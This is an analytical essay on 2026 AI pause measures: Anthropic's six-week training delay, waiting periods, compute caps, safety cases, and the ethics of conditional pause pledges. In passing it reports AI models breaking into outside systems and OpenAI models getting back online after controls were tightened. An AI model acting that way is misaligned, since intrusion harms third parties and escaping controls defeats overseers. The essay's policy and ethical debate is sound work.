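Anthropic had already paused some tests and some training by September, after its models broke into outside systems. No accident prompted its later decision to move the start of pretraining from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it would wait longer if necessary.

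Amodei announced several other measures on the same day. Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. As an experiment, it also adopted a 14-day waiting period before any model that advances the frontier can help improve later ones.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next six weeks on the later stages anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that somebody inside would expose a sham. That is some protection, but a whistleblower would have to know the original schedule, and schedules often slip. The METR evaluators working inside Anthropic could probably find out whether the delay was real.

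### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long such measures would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland, who works there, published the results the day after Amodei's announcement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
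|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

These numbers depend on some generous assumptions. The estimate for the legal waiting period Amodei proposed in November assumes the law will take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. His proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could introduce several modest upgrades without waiting. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic continues the experiment throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, which it hasn't promised to do.

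The figures are also medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. His group wants a far longer slowdown, so small estimates support its argument. But it was enthusiastic about waiting periods in general and called even the 14-day one "non-negligible".

### Why pausing one activity gains so little

Suppose Corvid Labs, the invented company from earlier, trains a model that would let its researchers work 50% faster than they do with the old one, then waits 14 days before using it for research. The researchers keep working with the old model during the wait, and in those 14 days they do what would have taken a little over nine days with the new one. The wait therefore delays Corvid's research by less than five days. If the same thing happens with six successive models, the total delay is 28 days.

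In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) did a similar calculation but assumed that nothing happened during each 14-day wait. He also assumed that there were six more generations of models before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considered these assumptions optimistic and still found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In Corvid's case, continuing research cuts the gain to a third of his figure, or four weeks. Lifland's model also gives four weeks for the later milestone, though it is much more complicated and the exact match is a coincidence.

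A delay to pretraining gains even less. Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks, so other work makes up for nearly all the lost time. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning and keep looking for better algorithms, and the January run will start with whatever its researchers have found. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's safety policy, they improve by more than 13% in six weeks. The postponed model will therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

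Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" compared with the lead that one American company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. By that measure, he was right. But Anthropic may delay its next product by six weeks and dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is a very poor result if the aim is to slow AI down.

But Anthropic's main aim was to have better protection in place before the next model existed. Six weeks of work on security might help a good deal even if the forecasts barely change. Nobody outside the company can tell yet, because it depends on what its staff get done by January.

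### Waiting periods or limits on computing power

People who want a bigger slowdown disagree about what to restrict. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that it's easy to say you want to pace the frontier but much harder to defend any of the mechanisms, all of which have flaws. The proposals are also very new. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, compiled their first list in less than a week in August.

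A longer waiting period is the most obvious candidate. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests six months as a stopgap, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. A waiting period gives evaluators time to study a model before it can influence its successors. It can also close the loophole for small upgrades if the rule restricts models by capability instead of by the date they were made. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version in which a company could use only models no more capable than those it had trained X months earlier.

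However, a waiting period only takes away some of the help that researchers get from AI. They also need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

where labor includes the work of AI models. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have scaled up its research computing to keep its faster researchers busy, and that once he allows for this, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, limiting the computing power should accomplish more than METR's figure suggests.

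Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to at most 15% from January 2027. This cuts research computing to 23% of its old level. In Tadepalli's formula, 0.23 to the power 0.45 is about 0.52, so software progress would drop to roughly half speed even with the same amount of labor. Labor would fall too, because the AI models that do research also need computing power.

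Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, far longer than any of the companies' own measures would. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. The cap would also hurt companies' business less than it sounds, because much of the computing power would go to serving customers. A company could sell more of its existing models while it developed new ones more slowly.

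In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about customers. In his economic model, a company can take computing power for safety research either from customers or from capability research. With his standard settings, taking it from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one percentage point more. But his model sets a deadline for every new capability, which rules out a long slowdown, so we can't use it to judge whether one would help.

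Computing caps are hard to enforce because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean count such work toward the cap but admit they can't define it precisely. Under their plan, companies would log every job that runs on their chips, classify it, and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. In the full proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that with extra safeguards the error could be about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% toward the cap might really be using 21%.

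Waiting periods need the same accounts, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Anthropic's 14-day promise has this weakness. The difficulty of checking therefore doesn't favor either design much. In a comparison of the two, elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, which seems sensible, since a cap slows research at once and a waiting period does more in the long run. They also think the two are close enough that people should push for whichever proves politically easier.

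### Pausing until a safety case succeeds

The other option is to stop a company until it can make a convincing case that its model is safe. OpenAI's September guidelines and the shared limits it proposed in November both lean toward this option. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

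Westover mainly objects that nobody currently knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on loose judgment while under enormous pressure to let development continue, and he expects them to give in. The company would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. He also worries that if a company's security is poor, someone could steal its methods and build a dangerous model, even if the company itself never used one.

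He compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. This is a good argument against relying on safety cases alone, especially if a company needs one only before it deploys a model. If it needed one before training, as OpenAI has suggested, a company that couldn't make the case would have to stop earlier.

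Westover also lists the risk that the pause would last too long. This seems to conflict with his prediction that auditors will approve nearly everything, but both could be true of different auditors. The pause has no fixed length, so how long it lasts depends on how much proof they demand. Caps and waiting periods are more predictable, but they slow a safe model as much as a dangerous one, and the company can go ahead with either when the time is up.

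### What the companies were willing to give up

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without waiting for anyone to join in, which refutes the cynical view that no AI company will ever stop anything while its rivals carry on. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, and its policy didn't require the November delay. Westover thinks such action is much better evidence than a promise, because it is hard to believe a company that says it will stop once things get dangerous.

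OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than they seem. A chemical company that has just had a leak will usually shut the plant to fix it, whatever it thinks about the chemical industry. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, then got online again after OpenAI tightened its controls, and carrying on could have been more expensive than stopping. Anthropic's delay is more impressive because, as far as anyone knows, nothing forced it. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious from outside. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when it had already raised its money but risked disappointing its new shareholders.

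None of these pauses was long enough for a company to lose its place at the frontier. A six-week pause is shorter than a lead of a few months, and OpenAI had also lost some time that autumn. The pause that Karnofsky feared under Anthropic's old policy could have lasted years. A company that accepts a late product might still refuse to fall permanently behind, and nothing in 2026 tested this. That test could come in January if Anthropic's security still falls short of its new standard while a rival is about to release a stronger model.

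## Whether a conditional pledge can meet an absolute standard

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed what they were doing when they paused in 2026. A developer can also make a conditional pledge and change nothing, and critics who hold an absolute standard can build a short argument on that fact:

1. Imposing a grave risk above a fixed limit is wrong, whatever others do.
2. Frontier development now imposes such a risk.
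3. A conditional pledge leaves a developer's conduct unchanged until its condition comes about.
4. So a developer that keeps building while it waits for the condition does not meet the standard.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it doesn't apply to every conditional pledge. Suppose Corvid Labs promises to stop as soon as its work exceeds the limit in premise 1. If premise 2 is true, its work already exceeds that limit, so Corvid has to stop today. The argument works against pledges that depend on what rivals or governments do. It works against a capability-triggered pledge only if the trigger is set above the limit, or if the tests don't detect that the company has crossed it.

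### Who accepts the argument

The most prominent attack on Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, mainly charges the company with hypocrisy and doesn't use this argument. It says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and courts investors and employees with "safety branding" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Most of this charge wouldn't apply to a company that raced just as hard but never mentioned safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the statement, also concerns the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct.

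That probably helped to attract signatures. Constantin notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that some signers are accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement, signed alongside three leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and they can hardly agree on a rule against building AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they are united by fear of a company that mistakes its own dominance for "the greater good".

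PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI models until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A company could in principle satisfy PauseAI by stopping until then. Stop AI, a protest group that Guido Reichstadter helped to found before his hunger strike, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its demand sets no condition for resuming development, so no temporary pause would satisfy it.

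In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is unsure whether a company may build something that could kill everyone because it expects to be more careful than its rivals. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job also takes on a greater responsibility, to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances". This view is very nearly the duty-to-seek-a-halt version, and it doesn't need premise 1. MIRI's draft treaty, which would prohibit even the next ordinary model, is much closer to the no-building version.

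Under an absolute standard, being better than the others may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be better than every available alternative and still "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic is great if its approach can solve the problems of AI safety, but that things look grim for everyone if those problems are much harder.

### Someone else would build it anyway

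An objection to Premise 1 is that if Corvid refuses to build a dangerous model, a less careful company will build it instead. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually with weapons scientists as the example.

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will probably pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, would tell George to take the job and think the answer obvious.

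Williams didn't claim to have proved that George should refuse, though Anthropic's critics might welcome such a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he wasn't defending an absolute ban on such work. He objected to how utilitarians reach their answer, because they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. This supports part of premise 1, because it means a developer can't settle the matter just by pointing at its rivals. But the words "whatever others do" go further than Williams did.

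Williams's other famous case is even less helpful to the critics. Jim is visiting a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right about Jim. A careful AI company can claim to be in Jim's position, doing something terrible to prevent something worse. With the invented figures from earlier, its participation lowers everyone's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 13%.

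But Jim knew what would happen if he refused, and the villagers understood the offer and were begging him to accept. The public hasn't begged the company to take part. The company also has only its own estimate of how reckless its rivals are, and it makes money if that estimate favors racing.

So premise 1 is hard to defend in every imaginable case, because a developer that knew it was lowering everyone's risk, and had their consent, would be doing them a favor. The premise is much easier to defend as a rule for companies that have to estimate for themselves whether they meet those conditions, and that profit from concluding that they do.

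### Counting all the effects

Jonathan Glover (2003) starts from an even more hostile position in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish edition of his 1975 paper on making no difference. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, Glover accepts that an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. He also sees that this could excuse even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it. His answer is to count all the effects of taking the job, which people who use the excuse rarely do.

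A scientist who turns down weapons work might do something useful instead, while a keener rival who missed out on the job probably wouldn't. Refusing on principle may also slightly improve the moral climate of science. A scientist who takes the job can still campaign against such research, but he will look like a hypocrite. Glover imagines one who takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, and warns that a person who lies all day at work may find it hard to stop elsewhere.

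These effects are larger for an AI company. Glover thought an obscure scientist's refusal might hardly matter, but that someone like Bertrand Russell could have an enormous influence by breaking with his peers, and Anthropic's position is much closer to Russell's.

George's laboratory also has one vacancy, which someone will fill, whereas the AI industry has no fixed number of companies. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would take over many of its customers and researchers, but they would have one fewer competitor pushing them to move quickly.

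A developer might add that its own share of the risk is small. Glover answers this argument with a story in which a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers of one lunch each. They later feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes only one bean from every bowl, too little for any villager to notice. The villagers still lose their lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If five developers contribute equally to a 10% chance of killing everyone, each contributes 2 percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

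This calculation assumes that each developer really adds to the risk. Anthropic denies that it does.

### Anthropic's defense of taking part

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice, where the odds are fixed. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them.

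Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In Glover's terms, Amodei is claiming that taking the job has good side effects.

He measures success in relative terms, by whether Anthropic reduces the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

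That footnote weakens his case for being at the front because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic doesn't have to lead if it can improve its rivals from second place. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's racing makes the others race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. The better practices don't justify that race if Anthropic's own are, as he believes, "woefully inadequate".

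CA23 (2026) is also critical in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. CA23 thinks Anthropic really intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and do alignment research until its lead runs out. But that lead will probably be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would speed up the industry for years to gain a few weeks of safety work near the end.

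Nobody has measured either effect. The recruitment story is believable, but it comes from the head of the company it makes look good, and a rival can copy a popular safety practice without slowing down. The evidence for acceleration isn't much better, though Amodei admits that it happens. Anthropic may well meet the relative standard. But anyone who accepts premise 1 will want to know how large the remaining risk is, and that can't be worked out from a comparison with a world without Anthropic.

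### When the others don't do their share

A developer could also object that premise 1 is unfair because it makes the one conscientious company bear the burden of other companies' lack of conscience.

The philosopher Liam Murphy defended a principle of this sort in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argued that people share the duty to do good. Each has to give up only as much as they would if everyone did their part, and nobody has to make up for those who don't. Suppose a joint pause would cost Corvid $2 billion, while a lone pause would cost it $10 billion because its customers would leave. Under Murphy's principle, Corvid would have to sacrifice only $2 billion.

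This excuse fails because Murphy was writing about duties to help people, whereas Corvid, if premise 2 is true, is itself creating the danger. A drunk driver has a duty to stop even if other drunk drivers don't.

Murphy's principle fits the duty to seek a halt much better, because campaigning for a treaty is a way of helping. It would also limit what "all it can" requires. If a serious campaign costs $1 billion and there are five equally rich developers, Corvid would owe $200 million even if the other four pay nothing. So8res would ask for far more, because he thinks deciding to build superintelligence creates the extra responsibility. That seems right, since a company that adds to a danger owes more toward ending it than a bystander does.

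### How large the risk is

A defender of the companies has some good evidence against premise 2. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Even Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice. If the danger is still to come, a company can keep developing AI for now and pledge to stop later.

But "low" may still be far above the limit. Russell's limit was a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million, and METR didn't claim that the risk was anywhere near that low. Today's models also help to build the next ones, so the risk of developing today's models includes some of the risk from their successors.

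People who have worked at the companies worry about those successors. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks the companies will expose everyone to "an unprecedented level of risk" if they carry on as they are. He expects that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person, with aims that differ from ours. He also thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had already resigned with an accusation that Fortune quoted in its headline, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

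These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and Benton was about to join METR, which does outside evaluations. Still, the heads of the companies can't easily dismiss them. So8res points out that they regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. He complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to what Coxon had meant.

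Critics can avoid measuring the risk by rewriting premise 2 as "No developer has shown that the risk is below the limit," which hardly anyone would dispute. Premise 1 would then have to forbid any work that nobody has shown to be safe, even if it is safe.

This rule is very harsh if the limit is Russell's, a yearly risk below 1 in 100 million. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit from a clean record alone, we would need about 300 million years without a disaster. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years. Developers would have to prove safety from an understanding of how the models work, as an engineer can calculate that a bridge will hold without building thousands to test. Nobody understands frontier models that well. For now, a risk limit that puts the burden of proof on developers forbids almost the same work as the no-building version.

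### What a sincere pledge is worth while it waits

Premise 3 isn't quite true, because a company may start preparing for a pause as soon as it promises one. Anthropic, for example, promised in June to research ways of verifying a pause. But a company can do that research without a pledge, or make a pledge without doing the research, so any benefit comes from the research rather than the pledge.

Another objection is that a sincere promise has some moral worth of its own. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a government that intends to retaliate if an enemy attacks it with nuclear weapons. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill huge numbers of innocent people to no purpose. But it may be right to have the intention if it prevents the attack. Kavka argued that this is because an intention can have effects of its own, even if nobody acts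 on it.

A pause pledge can also have such effects. If Corvid's promise makes its rival Egret more willing to stop, the promise has done some good before anyone stops. But a pledge has a weakness that a deterrent threat lacks, because it succeeds only if the company carries it out, whereas a threat succeeds if the government never has to carry it out.

Kavka's later toxin puzzle gives a reason to doubt that the pledge is sincere. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Because you know this now, Kavka thought that you couldn't form the intention, however much you wanted the money.

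A company that gains most by racing after its rivals have stopped has a similar problem. It gets good publicity for its pledge today, but its leaders can foresee that they will have every reason to continue when the rivals stop. They might sincerely want to intend to stop and still be unable to form that intention, unless something such as a large deposit gives them a reason to keep their word.

Even if Corvid manages to be sincere, its sincerity doesn't lower the risk that premise 1 forbids. If two factories poison the same river, and the owners of the first would stop if the second did, while the owners of the second would never stop, the first has better owners, but the people downstream are drinking the same water. Kavka's argument gives us reason to think better of Corvid, and perhaps to try to negotiate with it, without making the risk any smaller.

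The AI Futures Project avoids premise 3 by pausing first. Lifland would have the United States stop, negotiate with China and resume only if the talks failed. The plan is for a country, but a company could copy it by announcing, for example, that it has stopped and will start again in June if nobody has joined it.

This pledge is also conditional, but the company stops work on the first day, and the condition determines when it starts again. Lifland's stated goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which is very close to the no-building version. But he would let the United States resume before then if China raced. A strict believer in that version would therefore approve of the pause but condemn the resumption.

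### Four test cases

Corvid promises to stop if all its rivals verifiably do. They never do, so Corvid trains one model after another for years without breaking its promise. If its work is above the risk limit, it fails that version of the standard throughout, and it fails the no-building version too. It also fails the duty to seek a halt unless it did something to make its condition more likely to be met.

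**The same conduct without a pledge.** Egret trains the same models as Corvid but has made no pledge. The risk is the same, so the two companies must receive the same verdict under both the risk-limit and the no-building versions of the standard. A critic who condemns Egret but excuses Corvid is judging Corvid by what it has promised.

Corvid may even be worse than Egret, which makes no pledge and so at least misleads nobody. Some people made career decisions because they believed Anthropic's old promise to pause. If Corvid's pledge attracts talented engineers who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry, or persuades lawmakers that they needn't act, it increases the danger.

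Dunlin promises to stop training frontier models if its four rivals sign the same promise. It puts $10 billion in a trust and will lose the money if it trains a frontier model during the pause. It also campaigns openly for a law requiring everyone to halt, but trains at full speed in the meantime.

The deposit answers the toxin puzzle well because it gives Dunlin a reason to stop when the time comes. But Dunlin's models are no safer today than Egret's, so Dunlin fails the same two versions of the standard. Unlike the others, though, Dunlin can credibly claim to be doing its duty to seek a halt.

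Whether the claim holds depends on what else Dunlin could do. The appearance of hypocrisy that Glover described will hurt its campaign, and its work on automated AI research will make a halt harder to verify. If stopping would do more for a treaty than Dunlin's money and lobbyists can, then "all it can" includes stopping. Dunlin will reply that governments listen to companies at the frontier and would soon forget Dunlin if it left. That may be true, but a company that just wanted to keep going would give the same reply.

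In this case, Fulmar alone stops all frontier development, and a careless rival, Grebe, takes the lead. Fulmar immediately meets both the risk-limit and no-building versions of the standard, because it no longer imposes the risk. But under the invented figures from earlier, the total risk rises from 13% to 20%.

Fulmar's stop could still lower the risk if it helped bring about a general halt. Suppose a halt would cut the risk to 2% and could not happen while Fulmar was racing. If q is the chance that Fulmar's stop leads to a halt, the risk after it stops is 2q + 20(1 − q), or 20 − 18q percent. This is below 13% only if q is more than about 39%, which is a lot to expect from one company's example.

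If Grebe is only slightly careless, so that the risk under it is 14% instead of 20%, Fulmar's stop needs only about an 8% chance of leading to a halt. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on how much worse the next developer is.

Someone who holds an absolute standard doesn't need any of these figures to be favorable. In their view, Grebe is responsible for what Grebe does, and Fulmar has stopped endangering people. This is a respectable moral position, but it won't make anyone safer if the 20% figure is right. Fulmar would also fail the duty to seek a halt if it closed its laboratory and said nothing.

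### Which pledges could meet which standard

The table gives a verdict on each kind of pledge by itself, before any extra campaigning or spending.

| | Risk-limit version | No-building version | Duty-to-seek-a-halt version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability-triggered pledge** | Possibly. It would need a trigger at or below the limit and a reliable outside judge. Anthropic's old policy had neither. | No. The company can build until a model fails a test. | No. The company only has to deal with its own models. |
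| **Rival-conditional pledge** | No. The trigger is what rivals do, so the company can stay above the limit for as long as they race. | No, while anyone races. A joint pause would pass if it lasted until people knew how to build safely. | Not by itself. The promise may encourage rivals, but the company can wait for them without helping. |
| **Government-conditional pledge** | No. The company can exceed the limit until a law applies, and then the law does the work. | No, until governments order a halt. | Not by itself. The company would also have to work for the law or treaty it is waiting for. |

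The table has "possibly" in only one cell, for the kind of pledge that Anthropic withdrew in February. The other two kinds could lead to a halt that meets the absolute standard, but a company can't claim credit for that halt before it happens.

### What an adequate pledge would contain

Under the risk-limit version, Corvid could promise, "We will not train, use or release a frontier model until an independent regulator confirms that doing so carries a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 100 million." The pledge could use a different figure, but it must state one. The regulator must be able to stop Corvid and must count the risk from speeding up its rivals, and the pledge can't include an exception for when those rivals are reckless. Although the promise is conditional, signing it would mean stopping now, because nobody can yet prove that the risk is below the limit.

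An adequate pledge under the no-building version has to start with the company stopping work. It can set conditions only for starting again, such as the scientific consensus and public support that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires, and the company can't be the judge of whether they are met. The pledge should also prevent the company from selling its unfinished models and research to a competitor. Otherwise Corvid could close its own laboratory and hand everything to Egret, which could continue the work.

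The duty to seek a halt is the only version under which a company might keep building and still meet the standard. The company's pledge would mostly list actions and deadlines. Corvid would name the bill or treaty it supports, set a budget for promoting it and let foreign inspectors practice in a data center. It would also sign a threshold pledge, backed by a deposit larger than the gain from cheating, and forbid its lobbyists to work against a halt. Because a company can easily exaggerate its efforts, an outside body would have to check them every year.

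Corvid would also have to specify when it would pause to help the negotiations. It might promise to pause for two months as soon as the United States and China opened formal talks, whether or not its rivals joined in. Two months is short enough for Corvid to keep most of its business, and the negotiators would have an actual halt to inspect.
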